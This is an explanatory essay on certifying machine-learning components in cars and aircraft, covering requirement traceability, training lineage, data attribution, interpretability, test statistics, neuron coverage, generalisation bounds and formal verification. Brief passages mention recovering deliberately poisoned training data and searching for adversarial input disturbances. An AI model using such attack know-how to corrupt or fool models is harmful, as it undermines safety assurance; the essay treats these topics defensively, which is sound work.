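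ISO 26262 has long let car makers reuse software that was not written for their vehicle. A supplier can develop a component against assumed safety requirements, and the car maker then checks that the assumptions hold in its car. Alternatively, the car maker can qualify an existing component by specifying what it must do and showing that it does so. Both routes suit a braking library better than a general vision model, because the model's supplier probably assumed no safety requirements and nobody can fully specify the model's task.

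In draft guidance from January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration recommended that makers of medical devices identify any pre-trained model they had used, name the dataset used to train it and explain how they obtained the model. A maker that starts from a commercial general-purpose model may be unable to name the dataset.

A pre-trained model can shape a product without being part of it. In January 2026 Nvidia released the weights of Alpamayo 1, a driving model with ten billion parameters that is intended mainly as a teacher. Car developers can adapt it and then train a smaller model to imitate its outputs, and only the smaller model runs in the car. The teacher's outputs therefore serve as labels, and its mistakes have the same effect as an annotator's. By the principle for tools, developers may not have to qualify the teacher if they check its outputs independently, but if they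 accept millions of outputs unchecked, they are relying on a model whose training they did not control.

### Written specifications as training material

Some developers of general-purpose models write down in ordinary prose how a model should behave, and then train the model on the text. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. In *Deliberative Alignment*, published in 2024, Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI describe one way to do this:

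1. A model receives a request together with the relevant safety rules, and writes out its reasoning and an answer.
2. A second model, which also has the rules, grades the results, and the developers discard the poor ones.
3. The developers train the model on the remaining examples with the rules removed from the request, so that it learns to apply them without seeing them.
4. Further training rewards answers that the grader judges to comply.

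The same sentences therefore serve as requirements for human readers and as material for training. A programmer can write code that implements LLR-7.2 exactly, but training a model on a rule only makes it more likely to comply, so developers still have to measure compliance.

In 2025 Jifan Zhang and colleagues gave 12 leading models more than 300,000 requests, each forcing a choice between two values, such as fairness and business success. They then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec. On requests where the five disagreed strongly with one another, violations were 5 to 13 times as frequent as on others. The researchers traced many disagreements to ambiguous or contradictory rules. Three of the 12 models also judged compliance, and they agreed only moderately on what counted as a violation.

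## Can a requirement be traced into a trained model?

No weight in a pedestrian detector traces to a requirement the way the number 6,300 in the interlock's code does. That number comes from requirement LLR-7.2, which contains the same value, so a reviewer can look up why it is there, and the engineer knows which line to edit if the threshold changes.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems, explain that developers can trace a requirement to training data, learning parameters and test cases, but typically not to the lines of code or elements of the model that satisfy it. Developers can therefore show that the model handles particular examples, but not that it handles every case the requirement covers.

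One reason is scale. Durand and colleagues explain that a network often has millions of weights, and a different subset is active for each input, so nobody can follow the effect of a single weight on the output. A weight also means little on its own. For example, a tiny network that computes $3 \times \max(0, 2x)$ and another that computes $1 \times \max(0, 6x)$ give the same output for every $x$, so they meet the same requirements, yet they have no weight in common.

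Conventional traces make engineers justify their code, expose gaps and superfluous functions, and help engineers find the source of a fault. Practitioners particularly miss this last use. In the interviews by Habibullah and colleagues, seven of the 19 participants discussed how machine learning makes tracing harder. When a system misses a performance target, the mixture of models and ordinary code makes it difficult to find out why. Researchers have proposed several substitutes that link other artifacts and serve some of the same purposes.

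### Tracing images to parts of a domain

Aravantinos and Diehl consider the requirement that a function recognise obstacles in an urban context. A team could link every training image to this requirement, but the links would all be identical and wouldn't justify any particular image. They therefore propose a new artifact between the requirement and the dataset, the domain coverage model, which splits "urban" into parts such as one-way streets and roundabouts. Each image traces to a part, and each part traces to the requirement. For the pedestrian detector, a fragment might look like this (the numbers are invented):

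| Part of "town streets" | Training images |
|---|---|
| One-way street | 41,000 |
| Roundabout | 2,300 |
| Tram stop | 0 |
| Motorway inside the city limits | Not yet decided whether this is a town street |
| No matching part | 160, all taken in multi-storey car parks |

Like conventional traces, these links can be followed in both directions. The tram stop is like a requirement that nobody implemented. The car-park images are like code without a requirement, so the team must either add car parks to the domain or remove the images. The motorway is Aravantinos and Diehl's own example of a misunderstanding that the exercise can expose. They would treat complex labels the same way, for instance by checking that pedestrians' positions cover the whole image.

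Choosing the level of detail is difficult. If too many images trace to one part, the links justify nothing, and if too few do, the team will never fill all the parts. Aravantinos and Diehl don't define "too many" or "too few". They expect teams to find the right level only once they have some of the data, and they let teams write or revise the model then, as long as the artifacts agree in the end. This is realistic, but it lets a team define the parts to fit the images it already has, which would hide the missing tram stops.

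The SAFECOMP conference rejected the paper in 2019, and Aravantinos and Diehl published the anonymous reviews with it. One otherwise fairly favourable reviewer objected that the domain coverage model gives no confidence that the trained network will fulfil its high-level requirements. The objection is correct. A code comment reading "LLR-7.2" doesn't prove that a function is right either, but an engineer can use it to find the requirement and check those lines of code against it. With a link from an image to "roundabout", an engineer can judge whether the image belongs in the dataset, but not what the model learned from it.

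### Tracing trial and error

Aravantinos and Diehl instead trace the engineers' decisions for the network's structure, settings and weights. Because developers build a network by trial and error, the only justification they can give for a version is that it improves on the last one. They therefore trace each version to its predecessor and to the predecessor's score on a metric the team chose for the function. A reviewer can then check whether each change was an improvement.

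The team should use only one metric, and it must reflect what matters in use. If the team changes it, somebody has to recheck the whole chain of model versions. Suppose version 1 of a detector misses 100 pedestrians and raises 300 false alarms, while version 2 misses 130 and raises 200. If all errors count equally, version 2 is better, with 330 errors to version 1's 400. If a missed pedestrian counts five times as much as a false alarm, version 2 is worse, with a weighted error score of 850 to version 1's 800. In that case, the team should have rejected version 2, and every later version builds on it.

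Aravantinos and Diehl admit that developers can cheat by delivering their final network and claiming it was a lucky first attempt. Assessors could require every project to start from a catalogue of approved simple networks, but developers could still hide the steps in between and trace the last version directly to the first. Limiting each step, perhaps to one added layer, would prevent that but might also rule out good designs, since some networks improve only after several layers are added. The full history may also reveal trade secrets, which gives suppliers another reason to leave out steps.

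The chain has gaps even when everyone is honest. A network that another organisation trained for a different task has no score on this project's metric, so its earlier history can't be part of the chain. Small gains may also be due to chance, since models that differ only in their random seed score slightly differently. A convincing trace would need several training runs per version.

Like conventional tracing, this record makes engineers think about why they did something. The reviewer who objected to the domain coverage model called the record an excellent combination of design and testing traceability. But a single metric covers the whole function, so the record can't show which change served which requirement, and it doesn't help engineers find unintended behaviour.

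### Lineage

Lineage is the record of which data and settings produced which model. Aravantinos and Diehl note that teams easily lose track of which version of a dataset they used to train a given network. To make each training run repeatable, Durand and colleagues propose that the team record the data, the learning engine, the initial and final weights, and the training logs. They also compute a hash of each data item, a short code that changes if the item is edited or corrupted. If the team later finds that an annotator mislabelled a batch of images, it can use the lineage record to find every model trained on them. One interviewee in Habibullah and colleagues' study wanted such a record so that the company could show the public exactly which data it had used.

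Most lineage tools record whole datasets. Chen, Liu and Fayek (2026), in *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines*, describe FG-Trac, a system that follows each individual example:

1. The system replaces the identity of each example or person with a hash.
2. It logs whether the example is for training, validation or testing, and then logs events during preprocessing, training and prediction.
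3. At chosen points in training, it calculates how much each training example helps or hinders the model on selected other examples.
4. It combines the log entries into a single hash called a Merkle root, which changes if anyone alters any entry, and publishes this root on a blockchain.
5. An auditor who asks about an example receives its log entries and enough of the other hashes to recalculate the root and compare it with the published one.

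Chen and colleagues measured the drawback on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and on two sets of brain scans used to predict autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

| | CIFAR-10 | Autism scans (ABIDE) | ADHD scans (ADHD-200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 60,000 | 871 | 582 |
| Time per pass through the training data, without FG-Trac | 9.31 s | 0.53 s | 0.28 s |
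| The same, with FG-Trac | 9.47 s | 1.31 s | 0.83 s |
| Accuracy without and with FG-Trac | 76.4% and 76.2% | 82.0% and 82.0% | 82.4% and 82.7% |
| Size of the log | 1.2 GB | 1.1 GB | 0.48 GB |

Training on photographs took less than 2 per cent longer, but training on the scans took 2.5 to 2.9 times as long. Prediction speed did not change. The log grows in proportion to the number of examples and passes. At the CIFAR-10 rate of about 20 kilobytes per photograph, a million images would need about 20 gigabytes, which is practical to store. The contribution scores are more demanding because the computation they require also grows with the number of weights, and a car's detector has far more weights than the small network in this test.

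A matching root proves that nobody has altered the log since the root was published, but not that the log was ever complete. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their system doesn't stop an operator from switching off logging before the root is published. The system would still make Aravantinos and Diehl's cheat harder, because a team that logged every run as it happened couldn't later present its fiftieth attempt as its first. To cheat, a team would have to plan the deception in advance and train in secret.

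Even a perfect training log is of limited use as a trace. Training normally uses every example once per pass, so after 100 passes over 50,000 images, the log shows that each image was used 100 times. This is enough to establish whether a particular person's scan was used, which matters for consent and privacy, but not whether the scan affected the trained model.

### Which examples shaped an output?

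Training-data attribution tries to measure that difference. Suppose a detector misses a cyclist at dusk, and the team wants to know which training images are responsible. The most direct approach is to remove an image, train again and see what changes. In the notation of *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), slightly simplified, the effect of training example $z$ on a query $q$ is

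$$\Delta(z, q) = f(q;\, \theta_{D \setminus z}) - f(q;\, \theta_{D}),$$

where $f$ measures the model's performance on $q$, $\theta_D$ are the weights after training on the full dataset $D$, and $\theta_{D \setminus z}$ are the weights after training without $z$. With 100,000 images, this would take 100,000 further training runs.

Influence functions estimate the answer without retraining. Koh and Liang adapted them to deep learning in 2017 from a method in robust statistics. The estimate is

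$$\Delta(z, q) \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla f(q)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z).$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, and $\nabla L(z)$ describes how the loss on $z$ changes when the weights change slightly. $\nabla f(q)$ does the same for performance on the query. The Hessian matrix $H$ describes how sharply the average loss curves around the final weights.

Suppose a model has one weight, $w$, and always outputs it as the distance. Training sets $w$ to the average of 100 labels, which is 50 metres, but one of the labels is 149 metres by mistake. Removing that label and training again lowers the output to 49 metres, a change of −1. With the loss $L = \tfrac{1}{2}(w - y)^2$, the Hessian is 1 and $\nabla L$ is $50 - 149 = -99$, so the formula gives $-99/100 = -0.99$. The estimate is very close because the loss is quadratic and training has reached its minimum. A detector with a million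 weights has a Hessian with $10^{12}$ entries, which developers can only approximate, and its training rarely stops exactly at a minimum.

FG-Trac uses a cheaper score that avoids the Hessian. It takes the model as it was at several checkpoints $c$ and adds up how closely the gradients of two examples align:

$$I(z \to q) = \sum_{c} \nabla L(\theta_c, q)^{\top}\, \nabla L(\theta_c, z)$$

A positive score means adjusting the weights to do better on $z$ would also help with $q$. In Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, a photograph of a deer had scores between 8.85 and 12.14 for the deer photographs it helped most, and about −1.6 for some photographs of frogs, cats and horses. This pattern is intuitive, as they say, but it's weak support for the method because any program that could recognise similar pictures would give much the same ranking.

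A stronger check is to remove examples and retrain, which takes a lot of computation. *LoRIF* (2026) did this for 50 examples from a small training set of 1,024 text passages. To average out the randomness of training, it used 50 seeds. For each seed, it trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each left out a different one of the chosen examples. This took 2,550 training runs.

Recent work gives several reasons for caution about these scores.

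- The effect of removing one example is highly sensitive to randomness in retraining, according to *Under the Influence* (2026), and tends to miss the effects of groups. If three nearly identical images taught the detector to recognise wheelchair users, removing any one of them changes little, so each gets a score near zero.
- Different methods answer different questions. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) distinguishes what would happen on average to newly started models from what would happen to one model with the same initial weights and order of data. An assessor cares about the second question, because the product contains one particular model. Whether the scores are valid also depends on the training recipe.
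- The benchmarks conflict. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that BM25, a search method that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, beats gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and loses on others. BM25 never looks at the model, so a benchmark that it wins probably doesn't measure influence very well.

Attribution can still help when the training examples responsible for a failure are distinctive. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) reports that its method recovered the training examples that researchers had poisoned in controlled attacks. Attribution is therefore a reasonable way to choose which images a person should inspect after a failure. However, it links one output to some of the data without linking either to a requirement, and somebody has to notice the bad output first.

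### Looking inside the network

Mechanistic interpretability comes closest to a conventional trace because it tries to work out what each part of a network does. Researchers look for circuits, small parts of the network that drive a particular behaviour. If they could find the circuit that recognises pedestrians, they could link it to the requirement. Any circuit they couldn't link to a requirement would deserve the same suspicion as unexplained code.

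*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, reports that interpretability research has extracted features that people can interpret, found circuits for particular tasks and changed a model's behaviour through targeted interventions. But it describes the assumption that such understanding makes systems safer as largely untested, and it finds that different methods use incompatible measures of success.

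Two March 2025 results on language models show the limits of methods for interpreting them. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku arrived at its answers and reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for extracting features from a model's internal activity, helped detect harmful requests. On unfamiliar kinds of data, detectors built on those features did worse than a simple linear classifier applied directly to the internal activity.

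A circuit found on some inputs may also fail to explain the model's behaviour on others. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that small changes to an input can stop a circuit from matching the full network. It uses techniques from neural network verification to find circuits that provably match across a continuous range of inputs. A trace would need this kind of guarantee, but the guarantee applies only within the stated range, and nobody can state in advance the range of all images that show a pedestrian.

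Perhaps AI systems could read the weights instead of people. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) reports experiments in which language models examined the weights of small image classifiers. In one session, the model reported tracing the evidence for each class through only 7 of 77 channels in a layer. In another, it used 10 to 18 of 78 hidden units. In one session, a model wrongly concluded that a network for satellite images recognised animals, and so took the output for trees to mean "frog". Partial tracing led to both right and wrong conclusions. This is only indirect evidence of what the models can do, because it relies on their descriptions of their own work and nobody had asked them to run the whole calculation. But an assessor couldn't accept a trace that skips most of a layer, even in a network this small.

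### Irrelevant, or in need of a replacement?

According to a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), machine learning breaks some assumptions of current certification, including the assumption that source code traces to functional requirements. Engineers disagree about how to respond.

In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Cofer (2023) of Collins Aerospace calls the traceability objectives "irrelevant" to neural networks because layers, neurons, weights and individual lines of code don't represent design choices traceable to a specific requirement. He asks instead how developers can show that training has introduced no unintended behaviour. For level D software, he would test the requirements and add some information about the data, the operational design domain and the network's basic structure. He considers even level A possible for small networks with a few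 numerical inputs, if developers can justify the absence of unintended behaviour through mathematical proof or extremely dense testing. Complex networks, such as those that process images, can't yet meet that condition.

One of Cofer's examples shows how such a search can work without traces. He and two colleagues used a verification program to examine a network that steers aircraft away from collisions. The network always turned away from a dangerously close aircraft flying in the same direction, as it should. But they also found a failure that no link between requirements and weights would have revealed. In one case, the network didn't turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance.

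Durand and colleagues go further and treat the model as a black box. They argue that certification does not require a deeper understanding of the model's inner layers, because it depends on the performance of the whole system. This position is strongest when a table gives the correct output for every permitted input. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) compares a network with such a table across all the discrete inputs and stores every deviation, which leaves nothing to explain by tracing. The position is weaker for a pedestrian detector, because no such table exists.

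Others want developers to argue explicitly for what traces used to show implicitly. Bloomfield and colleagues record the missing trace in the safety case as a "defeater", a reason to doubt a claim. The developers must then reduce the doubt, for example by linking more tests to the requirement or by stating more clearly which cases the model can and can't detect. Stating these limits more clearly may make the product less useful, because the developers may have to restrict where people can use it.

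The Overarching Properties, which grew out of workshops organised by the FAA, build this approach into certification. According to NASA (2022), the idea is to find a set of properties that together make a system safe enough to approve, so that the authority only has to decide whether the system has them. There are three:

- Intent: the defined behaviour is what the users and other stakeholders need.
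- Correctness: the product behaves as defined under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: anything in the product that the defined behaviour doesn't require has no unacceptable effect.

Correctness and innocuity correspond roughly to the two directions of a conventional trace. An applicant no longer needs a link for every line of code, but must argue for both properties with evidence.

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a report for the FAA, applies the three properties to a hypothetical system at level A, the strictest. Neural networks process images from cameras on the aircraft, and the system uses their outputs to align the nose with the runway's centre line after touchdown. Paul and colleagues had previously made such an argument only for a level D function. They call the new results promising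 but want further work on robustness and practicality, and the report doesn't represent FAA policy. Cofer's assessment of image-processing networks therefore still stands. Such arguments also have no standard form yet. *Arguing machine learning assurance for certification* (2025) compared three and found that their strategies differed with the technology and its application.

A third group would put the effort into the specification. Shahbeigi and colleagues justify every link from the hazard of leaving the lane down to the model's accuracy, and end the chain there. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, gives a good reason to be strict about the text. In conventional development, a programmer may discover a gap in a requirement when they can't derive code from it. Training has no such step and produces a model however vague the requirement is. Zietsman writes about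 documents that govern AI systems, such as the standing instructions given to a language model, and wants each to define success, the checks on outputs and the conditions under which the document expires. None of the 34 documents in his sample stated when it would expire. Zietsman designed the scoring scheme himself and concedes that the scores can't validate the scheme. He also accepts that a complete document can't force a model to comply.

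Suppose a pedestrian detector also reports the people on bus advertisements, and the car brakes for them. In hand-written code, this behaviour would need its own lines, and an engineer checking the traces might ask what they were for. With a learned model, Cofer would look for the behaviour through tests and analysis. Under the Overarching Properties, the applicant would have to argue that the braking has no unacceptable effect. A stricter specification would include a requirement about pictures of people, with test images traced to it. Cofer is right that a link to the weights wouldn't help with any of this. But the applicant can make that argument, or write that requirement, only if somebody has already thought of bus advertisements or seen the car brake for one, whereas an engineer checking conventional traces can find unneeded code without knowing what to look for.

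## What can testing show about a trained model?

A tester can check one strut in the interlock with just two loads, 6,300 kg and 6,299 kg. The code contains a single comparison, so if the function is right on both sides of the threshold, it is right for every other load. Nobody can find such a threshold by reading a pedestrian detector, which may detect a woman in a red coat and miss her when she opens an umbrella. Testers therefore sample the situations the detector will encounter and estimate how often it errs. One failed test of the interlock holds up the release, but the team adds each missed pedestrian to a total and compares that total with a limit it set beforehand.

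### From a clean run to a failure rate

Suppose a detector misses each pedestrian with an unknown probability $p$, and it passes $n$ independent tests without a miss. The probability of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper limit on $p$ is the value at which a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

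By the statistical rule of three, a team that runs 300 tests without a miss can claim, with 95 per cent confidence, a miss rate below 1 per cent. It needs about 30,000 such tests to claim a rate below one in 10,000.

Even a good model is likely to fail a test that allows no misses. If the claim is that a detector misses at most one pedestrian in 10,000, a detector that misses one in 20,000 is twice as good as required, but it has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 30,000 tests without a miss. The team can instead allow a few misses and run more tests.

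| Failures allowed | Upper limit on the failure rate | Tests needed to claim one in 10,000 | Chance that a model with one in 20,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,400 | 31% |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 77,500 | 46% |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 169,600 | 77% |

The team has to choose a row before it starts testing. If it keeps adding tests until the number of failures fits some row, the chance of accepting a bad model rises above 5 per cent.

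A limit on the failure rate across all conditions is also weak evidence about rare ones. If one image in 100 shows a rainy night, 30,000 tests include about 300 rainy nights, which is only enough to support a limit of 1 per cent for that condition. With five kinds of weather and four of light, supporting a limit of one in 10,000 for each of the 20 combinations would take 20 × 30,000 = 600,000 tests. Each claim would still have a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. To be 95 per cent confident that all 20 are right, the team would have to cut that chance to 0.25 per cent per claim, which doubles the total to about 1.2 million tests.

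These numbers are large but achievable, unlike those needed for the most critical aircraft functions. Regulators expect a catastrophic failure less than once in a billion flight hours, so a failure-free test would have to last three billion hours. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded in 1993 that testing can't establish such rates for any life-critical software. Developers of conventional software can rely on evidence from their development process instead, but that evidence is weaker for a learned function, so its developers need test statistics more. A practical solution is to set a modest target for the model's failure rate, as Pai does with 10 per cent per image, and rely on the surrounding system to make up the difference, but then someone has to show that the errors don't coincide.

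### What breaks the bound

The derivation multiplies probabilities, which is valid only if the tests are independent. A camera running at 30 frames a second records 30,000 frames in under 17 minutes. Suppose those frames show 100 pedestrians for ten seconds each, and the detector either finds a pedestrian in all 300 frames or misses them in all 300. The team has then run only 100 independent tests and can claim a miss rate of at most 3 per cent, not the 0.01 per cent that 30,000 independent tests would support.

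Reusing a test set weakens the evidence it provides in a way that is harder to notice. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a detector on the same 30,000 images and ships one that makes no mistakes. If every version actually misses one pedestrian in 10,000, each has a 5 per cent chance of making no mistakes on the test set. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one version does so is 64 per cent. The team could correct for this by testing each version on about 60,000 images, provided it had chosen the 20 versions without looking at the test images. Once engineers study the failures and collect training images to fix them, no such correction applies, and the final model needs a new test set.

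The third assumption is that the tests come from the same distribution as real use. A detector might miss one pedestrian in 20,000 in clear air and one in 100 in fog. A test set without fog would support the claim of one in 10,000, and adding more fog-free data would only strengthen that support. But if 2 per cent of pedestrians on the road are in fog, the true miss rate is about 2.5 in 10,000. A speech recogniser in EASA's MLEAP project had this kind of weakness. Airbus had trained it only on recordings from French airports, and it performed less well with a wider range of accents.

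In practice, a shift in the data may do more harm than reusing a test set. In 2019, after researchers had reused the ImageNet test set for years, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new one, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set. But the models kept nearly the same ranking, which they would not have done if the best ones had only fitted the old images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. Since accuracy can fall this much even on a careful copy of a dataset, a few months of filming in one city may not represent the conditions a car will meet over its working life.

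### Code coverage and neuron coverage

Conventional developers have a second check, which doesn't depend on probabilities. For levels A to C, DO-178C asks them to measure structural coverage, the share of the code that runs during the tests based on requirements. Suppose somebody has added an undocumented maintenance override to the interlock:

```
int on_ground(int left_kg, int right_kg, int maint) {
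    if (maint) return 1;
    return left_kg >= 6300 && right_kg >= 6300;
}
```

No requirement mentions `maint`, so no test sets it, and the coverage report shows that `return 1` never ran. The engineer learns of the override without having suspected it. The code for one layer of a neural network looks like this:

```
for (int j = 0; j < n_out; j++) {
    float s = bias[j];
    for (int i = 0; i < n_in; i++) s += w[j][i] * x[i];
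    y[j] = s > 0 ? s : 0;
}
```

A single image runs every line, and it usually exercises both outcomes of the last line because, with thousands of neurons, some sums will be positive and others negative. *DeepXplore* (2017) tested 15 networks for tasks such as reading digits, steering a car and spotting malware, and found that ten random inputs were enough to run all the code.

It proposed neuron coverage instead, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test. The same ten inputs covered at most 33 per cent of the neurons, and no more than 1.5 per cent in the networks for ImageNet photographs. There was some evidence that neuron activity reflected the content of an input, since two images of the same digit shared about 74 of their 84 active neurons, whereas images of two different digits shared only 46.

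*DeepXplore* then searched for inputs that made similar networks disagree while also activating new neurons, and it found thousands of errors. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) attributes such successes to searching for troublesome inputs and doubts that coverage contributed much. The figures in *DeepXplore* are consistent with that explanation. In the first of three comparisons, the search found 871 errors without the coverage goal and 776 with it, although the 776 were more varied.

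The threshold is another weakness of neuron coverage. Raising it makes every neuron harder to cover, so a developer can change the score substantially without changing any tests. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered nearly all neurons, and reports that undiscovered errors remain after coverage reaches 100 per cent.

NLC, a later criterion designed to do better, has no threshold and measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding tests can reduce this coverage. For a single neuron, two tests that produce outputs of +10 and −10 have a variance of 100, and adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. NLC's inventors had proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score, but then the score depends on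 the order of the tests. The same four tests score 62.5 if the small outputs come first and 100 if they come last. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.42 per cent. The score also has no maximum, so a tester can't use it to decide when to stop.

Raising coverage also doesn't seem to produce better models. The replication *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) found that retraining on examples that increased coverage worked no better than retraining on others. In the newest study, *Antidote or Placebo* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026), inputs that made a language model fail added just 0.32 per cent more coverage than inputs that contained only harmless noise. The coverage criteria were better indicators of variety, ranking test sets correctly in 26 of 33 configurations on one measure and 30 of 33 on another.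 Low neuron coverage may therefore be a useful warning that a test set lacks variety, but high coverage is no reason to stop testing or to skip the check that exposed the maintenance override.

### Generalisation bounds

A generalisation bound limits how much worse a model can do on new inputs than on its training examples, and in its classic form it needs no test set. The simplest version treats training as a choice from a finite set $H$ of possible models. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

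$$R \le \hat R + \sqrt{\frac{\ln |H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\hat R$ is the error rate on the $n$ training examples and $R$ the error rate on new inputs from the same distribution. The term $\ln|H|$ is the price of choice, because the more models training can choose from, the more easily it finds one that fits the examples by luck.

For a network with a million 32-bit weights, $|H|$ is $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ and its natural logarithm is about 22 million. With 60,000 training images and $\delta = 0.05$, the square root is 13.6, so the formula bounds the error rate at 1,360 percentage points above the training error. This bound is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 100 per cent. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take 4.4 billion images. If the formula is instead applied to one finished model and 10,000 fresh test images, $H$ contains only that model, so $\ln|H|$ is zero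 and the margin is 1.2 points.

Researchers have derived much more sophisticated bounds, and the MLEAP consortium tried a selection of them. On a reference network that classifies small pictures of clothing, the loss was 0.14 in training and 0.23 on the test set, a gap of 0.09. The bounds calculated after training allowed gaps from 1.62 to 14.4, although a model that gives all ten classes equal probability would have a total loss of only 2.3. With a smaller network of about 425,000 weights, the loosest of these bounds fell to 0.8, but accuracy also fell, from 91 to 89 per cent. The consortium also found that choosing a network by the bounds gave a different result from choosing one by experiment.

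The aviation models gave a clearer split. These are the ranges of four bounds, calculated after training:

| Model | Weights | Range of the bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Detector of dents in aircraft | 7 million | 15 to 4,642 |
| Air-traffic speech recogniser | 310 million | 7 to 16,425 |
| Collision avoidance for drones (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 per network | 0.008 to 0.1 |

The bound works well for ACAS Xu because each small network is trained on more than 13 million examples, but it limits only the average error. The networks give each possible manoeuvre a score, and two scores may differ by only 1 per cent, so an even smaller error can change the advice. Galibert and colleagues therefore treat bounds as informative for moderately sized networks and inconclusive for deep ones. For deep networks, the consortium relies instead on what EASA's report calls "a bundle of clues", including simulation, learning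 curves and an expert's explanation of the remaining errors.

The consortium was probably wrong to dismiss as useless a bound that uses held-out data and counts the candidate models. It treated the number of candidates as infinite because anyone can make another model by slightly changing a weight. But a team can list its candidates before it opens the held-out set. Even with a billion candidates and 10,000 images, the formula above adds only 3.4 percentage points. That is too loose for a claim of one in 10,000, but adequate for a requirement like Pai's.

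### Robustness tests

The methods so far concern averages over many inputs. A robustness test changes a single input and checks whether the output stays acceptable. Sources define robustness differently. Cofer uses "stability" for small disturbances around the training examples and "robustness" for inputs near the edge of the operational design domain, while Galibert and colleagues report that ISO standards tend to use "robustness" for both.

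Suppose a classifier reads images of 28 × 28 pixels, and its answer must not change when each pixel shifts by up to 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. Each pixel then has 17 possible values, so one image has $17^{784}$ variants, or about $10^{965}$. If a tester tries 30,000 of them at random and none changes the answer, the rule of three limits the share of harmful variants to one in 10,000, which still allows about $10^{961}$ of them.

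Whether rare disturbances that make the model fail matter in practice depends on their source. Random sensor noise will almost never produce one. An attacker can search for one by calculating how the output responds to each pixel and shifting every pixel in the direction that makes the output worse. Such a search often succeeds within seconds where random trials find nothing, but a failed search doesn't show that no such disturbance exists.

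### Formal verification

A formal proof covers all $10^{965}$ variants at once. The verification program calculates with ranges of values instead of single values. Take a tiny network with one input $x$ between −1 and 1, two neurons and one output:

$$h_1 = \max(0, x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, -x), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2$$

The task is to prove that $y$ never exceeds 1.5. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so the program calculates that $y$ lies between 0 and 2, and the proof fails. The property is still true, because the two neurons are never active together. The program can prove it by splitting the problem into two cases. When $x \ge 0$, the second neuron's output is 0, and when $x \le 0$, the first neuron's output is 0. In both cases, $y$ is at most 1.

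Urban and Miné call a method sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it can prove everything that is true. The rough calculation is sound but incomplete, which is why it raises a false alarm. Splitting removes the false alarm, but every neuron that might be on or off can double the number of cases. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 such neurons, and therefore up to $2^{300}$ cases, although good tools rule out most of them early. Some tools are sound only for exact real numbers, but the aircraft's computer rounds, so a proof that leaves no margin for rounding error may not hold for the program on the aircraft.

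The size of network a verification tool can handle depends on how much it has to prove. ACAS Xu takes only a handful of numbers as input, so tools can check a rule over whole regions of input, such as every position of an intruder within a given distance. For images, Galibert and colleagues found in 2024 that most provable properties are local, meaning they hold only around particular examples. By 2025, the benchmarks of VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for verification tools, had included VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. The properties covered changes ranging from a single pixel to slight changes in all 150,528 input values. In 2026, certification work still mostly uses small cases, such as Arief and colleagues' blur network.

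Larger models can be certified statistically. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter showed in 2019 that if a classifier labels many noisy copies of an image and the most common label is taken as the answer, that answer provably stays the same under changes to the image up to a certain size, apart from a small chance of error in counting the labels. On ImageNet, 49 per cent of their answers were both correct and certified against changes of total size 0.5. Spread evenly over the image, a change of that size alters each pixel value by a third of one brightness step, far less than snow on a windscreen would.

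A local proof also doesn't show that the original answer is correct. If the detector overlooks a child in a test image, a tool may prove that it still overlooks the child under every small disturbance. The proof covers only that image, so a team that wants to know how often new images have the same guarantee must count them in a sample, and the $3/n$ bound applies again.

### Behaviour nobody asked for

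The NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) includes robustness, coverage and formal methods in the evidence it recommends for learned functions in aircraft, but leaves open how much is sufficient. These kinds of evidence are far from interchangeable when the concern is unintended behaviour, as with the detector that reports people on bus advertisements.

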